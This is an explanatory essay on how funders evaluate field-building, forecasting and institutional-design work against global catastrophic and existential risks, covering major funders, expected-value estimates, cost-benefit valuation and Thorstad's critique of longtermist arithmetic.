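# Field-building, forecasting and institutional design for existential risk governance, and how to judge their effect

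## What this work is, who does it and who pays for it

Global catastrophic risks are risks of serious harm to people across the world, such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced AI. Most work against them deals with one hazard at a time, but some aims to lower several risks at once by training and connecting people, producing forecasts, or designing the institutions that govern the risks. Foundations and donor funds pay for much of this work, and they have trouble telling whether it succeeds.

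### Terms

The most widely cited definition of "global catastrophic risk" comes from Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, whose 2008 book brought the phrase into use. They defined it as a risk that might inflict "serious damage to human well-being on a global scale". Jehn, Engler and colleagues remark in *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (2025) that this may also be the vaguest definition. Other writers narrow it to the death of a significant fraction of humanity, or a significant worldwide loss of well-being. Coefficient Giving, on the page for its *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* fund, gives the example of a pandemic that collapses the world economy.

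People could recover from a pandemic like that, whereas an existential risk is a risk of something they could not recover from. Bostrom introduced the term in 2002 for outcomes that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Human extinction is the obvious case, and some writers would add a worldwide dictatorship that never ends. Every existential risk is also a global catastrophic risk, but some global catastrophic risks are not existential. The difference can matter to a donor. In work that Jehn and colleagues summarise, the risk researcher Seth Baum argues that near-term benefits alone justify most measures against global catastrophe, and that the rest are justified only if the long-term future counts as well.

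Direct work addresses a single hazard. For example, suppliers of synthetic DNA can screen orders so that they do not unknowingly make a dangerous pathogen for a customer. Cross-cutting work is meant to lower several catastrophic risks at once. For example, several governments have tried commissioners for future generations, whose mandate is to get lawmakers to consider how legislation will affect future people. Such a commissioner could in principle improve decisions about pathogens, AI and nuclear weapons.

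Whether that is a good idea depends a lot on whether the hazards share causes. If governments neglect pandemics and AI for the same reasons, one reform might help with both. If the reasons differ, the money is better spent on direct work. *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk* (Nathan and Hyams, 2021) offers some evidence for shared causes. Nathan and Hyams interviewed 16 people in late 2019 and 2020, including officials from the UK government, the US Congress, the United Nations and the European Commission. Interviewees from different institutions, working on different technologies, expressed scepticism about existing safeguards. A UN lead on health security thought it would be too late to act if a crisis hit the next day, and an author of AI policy was unsure what the response to a large AI crisis would be. Nathan and Hyams conclude that it is useful to treat the governance of catastrophic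 risk as a single problem. But they recruited through trusted contacts and referrals, and everyone they interviewed worked on AI or biotechnology, so the result does not carry over easily to nuclear war or climate change.

### People, probabilities, rules and bodies

Field-building, which some funders call capacity-building, increases the number, skill and coordination of people working on a problem. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that works on making AI systems trustworthy, runs a field-building initiative called FAR.Futures. Its events, outreach and other programmes are meant to build and coordinate the fields of AI safety research and AI governance. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, recommended $6.65 million over two years for FAR.Futures, according to the grant text in Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Field Building (2025)*.

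FAR.Futures is an awkward fit for the definition of cross-cutting work because it concerns a single hazard, but its money came from Open Philanthropy's budget for capacity-building across global catastrophic risks. This mismatch is common because people tend to organise around a particular hazard. Field-building is still at least potentially cross-cutting because people, unlike a DNA-screening tool, can move from one hazard to another. In 2020 the number of new academic documents on catastrophic pandemics rose, while the numbers on every other topic in the field fell or stayed level. Jehn and colleagues suggest that researchers had switched to COVID-19.

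Forecasting produces probabilities, which people can check later. Coefficient Giving points out that "probably" may mean 60% to one person and 90% to another, so nobody can score a forecaster who doesn't give a number. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is the psychologist Philip Tetlock, studies how to make forecasts more accurate and more useful for public policy. Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute — Science of Forecasting* reproduces the text of two Open Philanthropy grants to the institute, worth about $6.3 million over three years, for a new forecasting platform and tests of different forecasting techniques.

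Institutional design means choosing the mandate, powers, membership, funding and procedures of a body that makes or informs decisions. It sometimes produces actual rules and bodies, but more often proposals for them. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, works on such questions for AI. It began inside Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and later became independent (The Decoder, *Nick Bostrom sparked a global AI debate but his institute couldn't survive*).

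In October 2026 Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Fund* put $70,000 into a feasibility study for an independent Global Space Operations Centre, which does not yet exist. The centre would pool tracking data from middle powers and commercial satellite operators. It would be independent so that rival states have evidence that neither side controls. Without such evidence, a state might mistake an accident in orbit for an attack on the systems that command its nuclear weapons. The centre's designers have to make choices about membership, independence and access to data.

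### Where the field came from

People worried about human extinction before the field existed. The first nuclear weapons prompted large protest movements and warnings from atomic scientists, and climate change later made many more people familiar with the idea of a global threat. Catastrophic risk became a distinct research subject only in the 2000s. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, initially for three years. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the Future of Life Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk followed. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) and Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) brought the subject to a wider public.

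The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford lasted 19 years. By its own account, it closed on 16 April 2024 because the Faculty of Philosophy had frozen the institute's hiring and fundraising from 2020 and then decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff contracts. The institute's final report, as summarised by The Decoder, concedes that more effort on university politics might have been needed to keep the faculty's support. Money and ideas were evidently not enough to keep the institute open while its host could veto hiring.

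The legacy of the Future of Humanity Institute shows how hard it is to assign credit. In its closing statement, the institute lists existential risk, effective altruism (a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to look for the best ways to help others), AI alignment and AI governance among the ideas it contributed to. It also says that AI companies and government agencies now pursue topics that once struggled at the edge of a philosophy department. That may well be right, but an institute's own account is weak evidence of its influence. Outside accounts can also be wrong. The subtitle of Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* credits the institute with giving the world the concept of existential risk, although Bostrom published his paper on it three years before the institute opened.

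### How large the field is

Jehn and colleagues provide the best count of the research. They searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of academic publications, for every document that mentions "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk", and found 3,437. They then grouped documents that cite the same references, removed groups on unrelated topics (some medical papers use "existential risk" in another sense), and kept 1,105 documents in ten clusters. Output grew from about 10 documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. AI is the largest topic, followed closely by climate change. The governance cluster, which includes much of the thinking about institutions, has shrunk as a share of the total since the early years.

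Authors in the United States and the United Kingdom account for about 60% of the publications. About three quarters of all authors are men, including all ten of the most prolific. A small group wrote most of the papers in two clusters, the foundational texts and the work on food security after a catastrophe. Authorship is more widely spread in the other clusters. Many of the most prolific authors work, or worked, at four organisations: the Cambridge and Oxford centres, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, and the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters. This concentration matters to field-builders because researchers outside the two leading countries have few places to start.

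These figures come from a search that covers only work using the field's own vocabulary. The literature that bears on catastrophic risk is much larger, since a paper on reactor safety or vaccine supply may never mention either phrase. The yearly totals also include some false positives. Several of the reviewers work at organisations they describe, including the lead author, who is at the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters. The number of papers is also a poor guide to influence. Jehn and colleagues note that the field has no unified measure of impact, so they use citations and a relevance score. Bostrom, Ord and Ćirković stand out on those measures, but Baum and David Denkenberger have the most documents.

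### Who pays

The research literature is small, but the money around it is now substantial. Coefficient Giving began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017 as Open Philanthropy (GiveWell, 2017) and announced its present name in November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Its chief executive, Berger (2026), reports in *2025 Letter from the CEO* that it directed over $1 billion in 2025, including more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reports that it was on track for $2 billion in 2026. Those totals include money for global health and animal welfare.

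Coefficient Giving has three funds for catastrophic risk: one for AI, one for biosecurity and pandemics, and Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities for work outside those two areas. The third is the main fund for cross-cutting work. Coefficient Giving says this fund has made more than 250 grants totalling more than $400 million, or very roughly $1.6 million a grant. The fund pays for academic research and fellowships, for field-building and coordination (including support for the effective altruism movement), and for students and professionals who want to move into the field. *Coefficient Giving* (2026), a notice from CSDE, a research centre at the University of Washington, describes one of the funder's open calls, which covers internships, residencies, courses, conferences and retreats for people at any stage of a career.

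The funds overlap more than their names suggest. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reported combined totals for technical AI safety, security and field-building: $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025, and over $1 billion expected for 2026. These totals don't show how much went to training people and how much to research. Commitments to this portfolio in August 2026 alone came to $352 million, nearly as much as the Opportunities fund reports having given in total. Biosecurity funding also grew, from $30 million in 2024 to more than $150 million in roughly the first eight months of 2026.

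Coefficient Giving stopped running its Forecasting Fund on 30 March 2026 and now makes its key forecasting grants through other funds, such as the one for AI. The Forecasting Fund had paid for forecasting platforms, research on methods, tournaments, and projects to get forecasts used in high-stakes decisions.

Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, is a much smaller funder. It launched its catastrophic-risk fund in 2022 with a remit that included field-building and probabilistic forecasting, according to its *Introducing the Global Catastrophic Risks Fund*. Its programme now has four portfolios: great-power conflict and nuclear risk, AI, biosecurity, and an "experimental" one. Its *Global Catastrophic Risks Program* describes the experimental portfolio as covering whatever does not fit the other three, including resilience to several hazards at once, detection and response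 systems that work whatever the threat, and forecasting infrastructure. Founders Pledge's *Reducing global catastrophic risks* reports that donors contributed $10.8 million to the programme in 2025 and that it supported 15 grantees.

Founders Pledge looks for projects for which the largest funders are too slow, too politically constrained, or too closely associated with particular actors. Its main example is unofficial diplomacy between rival powers. It estimates that philanthropists spend only $1 million to $4 million a year on such dialogues involving the United States. Some of its field-building also concerns diplomacy. In 2025, for instance, it paid to add AI to a training curriculum for arms control negotiators.

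Smaller applicants could once also apply to the Long-Term Future Fund, which had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million in total, or little more than $40,000 each on average. Its managers decided in 2026 to step back and close it, as they explain in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. EA Funds, which housed it, has opened a Transformative AI Fund instead, partly to prepare for an expected surge in donations from AI wealth. The new fund will still support field-building and forecasting, but mainly where they serve AI safety and governance, and it will support biosecurity and nuclear projects only where they overlap with AI. Longview Philanthropy is also closing its Emerging Challenges Fund, according to Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*.

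More money is available than ever for AI-related training and forecasting, but projects on other subjects, such as resilience to any large disaster, have fewer possible funders. The Opportunities fund and the experimental portfolio at Founders Pledge are still options, although Coefficient Giving says its work on catastrophic risk focuses primarily on AI and bioengineering.

### Why results are hard to see

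All these funders want to prevent a catastrophe, but a year without one looks the same whether or not their grants worked. Suppose, for illustration, that a catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of striking in any given year, and that a programme halves that chance. Even with so large an effect, the chance of getting through twenty years without the catastrophe rises only from about 98% to about 99%, so twenty quiet years are almost no evidence that the programme worked. Nor can anyone rerun those years without the programme to compare. An assessor of direct work can at least test part of the mechanism, for example by sending a DNA supplier a dangerous order and seeing whether the screening catches it. A course or a forecast reduces risk only if someone then takes a job or changes a decision, and other people have usually contributed to that result. This is one reason some funders ask for stronger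 evidence from cross-cutting proposals than from direct work.

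## Tracing the path from the work to lower risk

A theory of change sets out the steps by which a programme's backers expect it to lower risk. Although nobody can observe a catastrophe that was prevented, most of these steps are visible. An assessor can check them long before any effect on the risk itself could be seen, provided that each step is specific enough to tell whether it has failed.

Each link between the work and lower risk should be checkable, with an observable result, a date, and a number below which the funder will conclude that the link has failed. For a biosecurity course, the link might be that at least 6 of the 30 graduates will hold full-time jobs in pathogen detection by June 2029. That prediction could turn out false, while a claim that the course will "strengthen the biosecurity field" hardly could. The funder should write the number down before paying out the money,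 because almost any result can look like progress afterwards.

Published theories of change can fall well short of this. The one in Founders Pledge's *Longtermist institutional reform report* links short-term and intermediate objectives to a long-term vision. (Longtermists are people especially concerned with the distant future.) One short-term objective is to represent future generations in politics, for example through commissioners or parliamentary committees. Policymakers would then have more reason to plan ahead, institutions would get better at foreseeing and preventing existential risks, and the risks would stay low. The mechanism is plausible, but the theory includes no dates or quantities. Founders Pledge calls it "high-level" and says it is uncertain how much such reforms would change policy. A funder could check the first link by asking how many bills a commissioner got amended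 within three years.

### Three chains

The table shows one chain for each kind of work. The times are approximate. Near-miss applicants are people who scored just below a programme's admission threshold.

| Link | Evidence to look for | When to look |
|---|---|---|
| Course → career change | Graduates' jobs, compared with those of near-miss applicants | 1–3 years after the course |
| Career change → useful research | Use of the results by people outside the graduate's own circle | 2–5 years |
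| Research → adopted safeguard | A company rule, standard or regulation that contains the method | 3–10 years |
| Safeguard → lower risk | Tests of the safeguard, such as mock attacks | After adoption |
| Forecast → reader | A named decision-maker who had the forecast before deciding | Weeks |
| Reader → changed decision | Written plans from before and after the reading | At the decision |
| Changed decision → lower risk | Whether the agency carried out the decision, and what changed | 1–5 years |
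| Proposed body → enactment | A statute or treaty, and a budget | 1–10 years |
| Enactment → use of powers | Inspections, published findings, refusals of permission | 1–3 years after opening |
| Use of powers → lower risk | Changed conduct by the companies or states concerned | 2–10 years |

The last link in each chain is the weakest, because a test or a change of conduct only stands in for measuring risk. Earlier links can break too. *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, by Shulman and Thornley, recounts that a US spending bill, the Build Back Better Act, originally contained $2.7 billion for pandemic prevention. Congress dropped the money when the bill became the Inflation Reduction Act, so an evaluation that counted the draft as a success would have credited $2.7 billion that the final law did not include.

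Clancy (2024), *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, is a real case of a forecast reaching a reader. Clancy, a research fellow at Open Philanthropy, asked whether a philanthropist should try to speed up science, given that this might also bring forward engineered pandemics. Clancy compared tournament forecasts by superforecasters (people with a record of high accuracy in such contests) and subject experts with a break-even point. If civilisation survives in any case, the benefits of faster science outweigh the harms unless the new dangers raise annual mortality by more than about 0.15 percentage points. The forecasts were well below that. Once Clancy allowed for the possibility that civilisation ends, the answer depended on which group to believe, and Clancy leaned towards the superforecasters. The paper establishes the first link and shows how the forecasts bore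 on a decision. To establish the second link, an assessor would need to know which grants Open Philanthropy made or refused as a result.

### The estimate as a product

A chain becomes an estimate when someone puts a number on each part and multiplies:

*chance of delivery × chance of use × share that would not have happened anyway × relative cut in risk × baseline risk*

In an invented example, a group asks for $5 million to design a safeguard. It has an 80% chance of delivering the design, and if it does, there is a 20% chance that governments will adopt it. The funder estimates that only 30% of the benefit depends on the grant, because somebody else might have produced an equivalent safeguard. If adopted, the safeguard would cut the risk over the next decade by one hundredth, from 1% to 0.99%.

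0.8 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 1% × 1% = 4.8 in a million

That is about one in a million per $1 million. If each of the first three factors is half as large as assumed, the result is eight times smaller. Few funders could claim to know them to within a factor of two.

The chance of use often covers several links. For a course, 20% might stand for a 50% chance that a graduate moves into the field, an 80% chance that the graduate's research is useful, and a 50% chance that someone adopts it. Splitting the factor shows which link to check first, but it can also make the estimate too low. Ten links at 80% each multiply to only 11%, and that figure leaves out other ways a graduate could help. A graduate whose research nobody adopts may still help as a government adviser, for example. The estimate should include such routes, and some field-builders would also include the people whom graduates go on to recruit.

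Multiplying averages gives the wrong expected value when the factors are correlated. Suppose officials are equally likely to be receptive or hostile. If they are receptive, the chance of use is 40% and good enforcement cuts risk by 2%; if they are hostile, both figures are zero. The averages are 20% and 1%, which multiply to 0.2%, but the true expected cut is half of 40% × 2%, or 0.4%. Multiplying averages can also overstate the benefit. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) finds this error in a widely cited model of biosecurity spending by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie. They estimated the number of catastrophes separately from the life-years lost in each, although a riskier future has fewer life-years left to lose.

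Confusing units can cause large errors. A "1% cut" in a 1% risk leaves a 0.99% risk if the cut is relative, but no risk if it means one percentage point. The baseline risk must also cover the same period as the effect. Shulman and Thornley combine the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war into a risk of at least 17% over a century, which is about 1.85% a decade if the risk is constant. Multiplying a ten-year effect by the risk for the whole century gives an answer about nine times too high.

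Even with the right units, forecasters disagree widely about the baseline. Clancy calculates that the experts' forecasts imply an annual extinction risk from advanced biotechnology 140 times as high as the superforecasters' forecasts do. A funder who switches from one group's forecasts to the other's changes the estimated value of the same biosecurity grant 140-fold.

The product can also be negative. Founders Pledge lists several ways institutional work can do harm: publicity about a danger may give malicious people ideas, a cause may become identified with one political party, and a weak organisation may draw money and attention away from a better one. If one success in ten raised the risk by as much as each of the others lowered it, the net benefit would be a fifth smaller than if all ten had lowered it.

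### Testing a claim of breadth

Cross-cutting work has an advantage if its effects add up over several hazards. An evaluator can test this by multiplying the relative reduction in each hazard's risk by that hazard's baseline risk, then adding the results.

The table compares three programmes with the same budget. Its baselines are Ord's estimates for this century, as Shulman and Thornley use them. The relative cuts are invented. They assume that the whole budget buys a cut in one hazard of 0.03% of its baseline, or that a third of the budget buys a cut of 0.01%. The last three columns give the resulting fall in the chance of catastrophe, in parts per million.

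| Hazard | Baseline | All effort on AI | Effort split three ways | One output used for all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 30 | 10 | 30 |
| Engineered pandemics | 3% | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| Full-scale nuclear war | 5% | 0 | 5 | 15 |
| Total | | 30 | 18 | 54 |

Splitting the effort does worse than concentrating on AI, because it moves money from the largest risk to smaller ones. Breadth helps in the last column, where the same output serves all three hazards at no extra cost. A procedure that requires ministers to answer expert warnings might work like that. But if only the AI ministry follows the procedure, the total falls back to 30, and the programme should be judged against direct work on AI by the same standard.

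The result also depends on which outcome the funder cares about. Ord puts the chance that nuclear war causes an existential catastrophe this century at 0.1%. With that baseline, the nuclear entry in the last column drops from 15 to 0.3, and AI then accounts for about three quarters of the total. Ord's AI figure dates from 2020 and is based on a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120. Shulman and Thornley say AI progress has since exceeded almost all expectations.

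Adding up the risks from different hazards slightly overstates the total because two catastrophes can overlap, so Ord's 10%, 3% and 5% combine to 17%, not 18%. Overlap between safeguards matters more. In an example from Shulman and Thornley, an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of infecting more than 1,000 people, and an outbreak of that size has a 10% chance of leading to existential catastrophe, so the total risk is 1%. Safer research would halve the first chance and early detection would halve the second. Either measure alone removes 0.5 percentage points, but whichever comes second removes only 0.25. Similarly, a cross-cutting programme is worth less if direct work on each hazard will succeed anyway.

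Founders Pledge gives another reason for breadth. Nobody is sure which risk is worst, so flexible work that can address several of them is attractive. This argument holds only if the work can shift to a different risk later, as trained people can. A programme that just splits its effort equally among three hazards does no better on average than one that picks one of them at random.

### From lower risk to a money value

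A finance ministry will struggle to judge a fall in risk of a few in a million unless someone compares it with other ways of saving lives. Shulman and Thornley do this using the ordinary cost-benefit analysis that US agencies already apply to road safety and pollution. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and start from the risk of 1.85% a decade. At that risk, an average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such an event over the decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

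They propose a package of measures that includes better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, nuclear risk reduction, and research on AI safety and governance. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. The valuation then goes as follows:

1. At least five ninths of the world's people would die in the catastrophe, so the package lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points. Over 330 million people, that is 181,500 expected lives.
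2. The US Department of Transportation values a statistical life at $7 million at the lowest. This figure reflects what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death, and it puts the benefit at $1.27 trillion.
3. The benefit arrives over a decade, so Shulman and Thornley discount it by 7% a year for ten years, which leaves $646 billion.
4. About 80% of the life-years saved belong to Americans alive today. Their share is $517 billion, which still exceeds the cost.

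These are Shulman and Thornley's cautious figures. They think a 0.5 percentage point cut in risk is more likely, which would make the benefits more than five times the costs. If the calculation also uses the department's main value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

The result depends on the reduction of 0.1 percentage points, which they judged rather than measured. They think the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of a thousand worlds like ours. On the cautious assumptions, the package breaks even at about 0.06 points, so there is not much room for error. By their costing, about 94% of the money goes to pandemics and only about 3% to AI, the largest risk in Ord's figures. They do not divide the reduction among the hazards, so a reader cannot tell whether most of it comes from the pandemic spending or the small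 AI budget.

The pandemic measures can also be defended without forecasting an unprecedented event. Pandemics as bad as COVID-19 have occurred about once a century, so the annual chance of one is roughly 1%. Shulman and Thornley think cutting that chance by a fifth, or 0.2 percentage points, is easily achievable. One estimate put the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. On that figure, the cut would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the measures would cost.

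The same method can be used to check the invented $5 million grant. A fall of 4.8 in a million would be worth about $3.1 billion to Americans, some 620 times the cost. Per dollar, the grant would lower risk nearly 400 times as much as the whole package does on its cautious figures. That should make a funder suspicious, and the most likely source of error is the 1% relative cut. The package lowers the risk by about 5% of its level for up to $400 billion, so a single safeguard would have to achieve nearly a fifth of that reduction. Very high estimates often result from error, and a funder can correct for this by adjusting them downwards.

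### Thorstad's objection

Shulman and Thornley count only people who are alive now or soon will be. Many funders of work on existential risk also count people in the far future, whose interests can outweigh everything else. Bostrom calculated that if Earth can support 10<sup>16</sup> future lives, cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. The philosopher David Thorstad thinks such calculations overstate the value of the work, often by many orders of magnitude. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), he argues that a high estimate of existential risk weakens the case for reducing it.

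The argument begins with a simple model in which a century of human life has value *v* and the chance of extinction is *r* in every century. If a century counts only when humanity survives it, the expected value of the future is *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. That is four centuries' worth at a risk of 20%, and nearly a thousand at 0.1%. An action that cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, and leaves later risks unchanged, is worth *fv*. With a higher baseline, the same relative cut averts more risk now but protects a shorter future. These two effects cancel, so the baseline no longer affects the product above. For example, halving a 20% risk is worth half a century, the same as halving a 2% risk.

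*High risk, low reward* then relaxes the assumptions. If the value of each century grows linearly, a 10% cut in a 20% risk this century is worth half a century. If it grows quadratically, the same cut is worth 4.5 centuries. If value stays constant, even a 10% cut in the risk in every century is worth only five ninths of a century. The most relevant case for institutional design is a body that eliminates existential risk completely for as long as it lasts. If it lasts three centuries, it is worth three centuries of human life, which is a great deal but not astronomical. Founders Pledge cites the Icelandic parliament, founded in 930, as proof that institutions can endure. But that example was picked because it survived, and Thorstad's argument requires effects over far longer periods.

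The value of reducing risk becomes very high again under what Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis, which holds that risk is high now but will soon fall permanently to a very low level. If risk is 20% per century for two centuries and then drops to 0.1%, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 16 centuries, but it is worth only 0.4 centuries if the dangerous period lasts twenty. Thorstad examines three reasons to expect a short period of danger (growing wisdom, richer societies spending more on safety, and settlement of other planets) and finds them inconclusive. He leaves aside the possibility, which many longtermists take seriously, that advanced AI ends the danger.

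*Three mistakes* applies similar reasoning to Millett and Snyder-Beattie's model of a $250 billion biosecurity programme that cuts biological risk by 1%. On their highest estimates of that risk, the programme costs between $0.125 and $5 per life-year saved. When Thorstad includes the other hazards that could end humanity, at a total risk of 20% a century, the cost rises to between $50 and $200. If the programme lowers risk only in the present century, it costs $250 to $1,000 per life-year, against roughly $100 for the best global health charities. Thorstad also argues that future populations may be small, with perhaps only 20 to 30 billion people still to come if birth rates settle at 1.66 children per woman.

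The point about other hazards strengthens the case for breadth if the programme's effects are permanent. Suppose two hazards each contribute half of a 20% risk per century. In the simple model, permanently halving one hazard raises the value of the future from 4 centuries to about 5.7, while halving both raises it to 9, which is three times the gain. If the cuts last only a century, halving both gains only twice as much as halving one.

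The most general reply is about uncertainty. Chappell (2025), in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, argues that Thorstad needs the time of perils to be vanishingly unlikely, not merely unproven, because even a 1% chance of enormous stakes makes the expected stakes enormous. By Thorstad's own figures, a 10% cut in risk is worth 0.1 centuries in the simple model. A 1% credence in a two-century danger followed by a risk of 0.1% raises that to about 0.26 centuries. If the later risk is 0.01%, the value rises to 1.7 centuries, seventeen times the original. The far-future value therefore depends on how low one thinks risk could eventually go. On the blog *Reflective Altruism*, Thorstad objects that replies like Chappell's assign a nontrivial probability to a strong claim without first arguing for it. Chappell is right about the arithmetic, but the arithmetic doesn't justify the 1% credence.

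Others dispute the assumption that risk stays constant. A commenter on Thorstad's post *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* argues that a larger and richer humanity should be harder to destroy, and another that a fall in risk is no stranger than risk staying high forever. Thorstad answers that humanity has a chance of never going extinct only if risk declines indefinitely and fast, and asks what mechanism would cause this. A commenter under *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* found that a slower decline, in inverse proportion to the number of centuries survived, already makes the expected future infinite. This is correct, but over any finite period the gain depends heavily on how fast risk falls. Suppose that risk starts at one in five per century. If it then falls to one in 10, one in 15, one in 20 and so on, the expected future over the next billion years is roughly 400,000 centuries.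 If it instead falls to one in six, one in seven, one in eight and so on, the expected future is only about 58 centuries, compared with 4 at constant risk.

Later centuries may also be worth much more than this one. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* argues that advanced technology could create immense welfare in a short time, even if humanity is doomed eventually. In a discussion started by Mathers (2025), *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*, Ryan Greenblatt adds that people may create vast numbers of digital minds, and that today's birth rates are a poor guide to how many. Another participant, Trammell, argues that Hilary Greaves and Will MacAskill had already rebutted a related paper of Thorstad's with the example of asteroid monitoring, whose benefits are relatively easy to estimate. That example gives little support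 to the case for a course or a commission, whose effects are much harder to predict.

*High risk, low reward* allows that some measures could be cost-effective enough to be justified by their benefits to people alive today, and Shulman and Thornley argue that some are. A funder can therefore value a grant first by its benefits to people alive today, then list any far-future benefit separately, alongside the probability the funder assigns to a short time of perils.

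## Why some funders ask for stronger evidence, and how to set the standard

Some funders want a clearer case from people who train researchers, run events or produce forecasts than from people who work directly on a hazard. Others ask for much less. Funders have no agreed rule, so the reasons some give for asking for more are worth checking.

### What funders require

The Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers, a group of funders that includes Founders Pledge and Longview Philanthropy, makes the plainest demand. Carnegie Corporation of New York, which hosts the consortium, published the terms in its *Second Call for Proposals* (2026). Every applicant must show a plausible link between the project and lower nuclear risk. The call includes a specific warning for field-builders: "General capacity-building without a defined risk-reduction pathway is unlikely to be competitive." They must also explain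 how expertise will turn into "practical influence".

The consortium asks applicants to explain how their work will have an effect, but none of its five published criteria requires measured results from earlier work. Applicants get 150 words to name the people they hope to influence and another 150 to describe what those people will do differently. The consortium also gives low priority to meetings, publicity campaigns and academic papers that have no route to a decision, so it isn't singling out field-building. Competition probably makes the test stricter in practice. According to the Global Challenges Foundation's *Call for proposals to reduce nuclear risks*, the first round in 2025 drew more than 500 applications and funded twelve.

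Meta Charity Funders, a group of donors who support organisations that help other charities, required applicants in its October 2025 round to be "clearly a better funding opportunity" than comparable direct charities, or than the best organisations they meant to help. The donors also wanted fairly short feedback loops and a plan for tracking progress.

Coefficient Giving's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*, by contrast, invites almost any project that increases the number of people working on AI risk, supports them or spreads relevant knowledge. It doesn't require a defined pathway to lower risk, although the reviewers may well look for one. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund falls in between. Its managers say in *Our grantmaking process* that they prefer a clear theory of change but will fund a project with a vaguer one if they think the project is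 good enough.

### Which reasons hold up

One common reason for a higher bar is that cross-cutting work has more steps that can fail. *EA risks falling into a "meta trap". But we can avoid it* (Hurford, 2015) describes a kind of plan that Hurford had funded. A donor pays someone to find mentors, the mentors advise student groups, the groups recruit students, and the students later give to charity. Each step seems to multiply the benefit, but each can also fail. People are bad at noticing this because a detailed story often seems more likely than any one part of it. Hurford therefore recommends more scrutiny for plans with more steps.

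If a funder has already multiplied the chances of success at each step, marking the result down again for the number of steps counts the same weakness twice. Errors in those estimates are a better reason for scrutiny. *Thoughts on the meta trap* (2016) points out that if every organisation in a chain overestimates its own effect, the overestimates multiply. Direct work can have long chains too, as when a laboratory method has to pass through a regulator and several companies before it protects anyone.

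Slow feedback and invisible outcomes are weaker reasons to ask for stronger evidence from field-building, because they affect nearly all work on catastrophic risk. *Evaluation report* (Townsend, 2023) assessed Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund for Giving What We Can, which recommends charities and funds to donors. It found few direct feedback loops, short track records and no widely agreed measures of success. Experts often disagreed about whether a grant was good or bad on balance. These problems applied to grants against catastrophic risk generally, not just to field-building. A training programme can even give quicker feedback than research on a hazard, because funders can see within a few years whether its graduates have found relevant jobs.

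A particular problem in field-building is that several organisations can each claim full credit for the same result. *Thoughts on the meta trap* gives the example of Alice, who meets a local group, attends a workshop, gets career advice and signs two giving pledges. Five organisations each spend $1,000 on her, and she goes on to do $2,000 worth of good. If she would have done none of that good had any one of them been missing, each can truthfully claim $2 of benefit per dollar. Together, though, they have spent $5,000 to produce $2,000 worth of good. A funder who looks at each grant separately could approve all five.

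Average results can mislead in a similar way. Giving What We Can once claimed that it raised $104 for every dollar it spent, or $6 on its pessimistic calculation. *Thoughts on the meta trap* notes that the next dollar usually goes to the least effective activity, and suggests that it might raise less than a dollar on the pessimistic assumptions. New activities can share existing costs, such as a website, which raises the return on the next dollar, but the post treats this as a smaller effect. A funder therefore needs an estimate for the activity that the new money will pay for.

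Evaluators may also be too close to the people they judge. Giving What We Can had started the fund that Townsend assessed, and managed its communications until partway through the evaluation. Both organisations belonged to the same legal entity. Townsend disclosed all this, and the evaluation ended in a recommendation. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, then head of Open Philanthropy, wrote that programme staff were sometimes friends with their advisers and grantees. Karnofsky thought the organisation would lose some of its best ideas if it excluded such people. Open Philanthropy stopped publicly disclosing these relationships in August 2017.

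This is a serious worry, but stronger evidence from applicants is only a partial remedy. A friendly reviewer can interpret good data generously or excuse missing data. Using an independent evaluator addresses the problem more directly. Independence is especially needed in field-building, where a reviewer may have entered the field through the programme under review.

Hurford warns of a "meta trap", in which a movement ends up funding mainly its own growth. Hurford compares it to an imaginary student society called Club Club, whose members meet only to discuss how to recruit more members. "Meta" work here means promoting effective altruism or raising money for its charities, instead of working on a cause directly. In 2015 Hurford did not think effective altruism had fallen into the trap, and aimed to split personal donations equally between meta work and direct charities.

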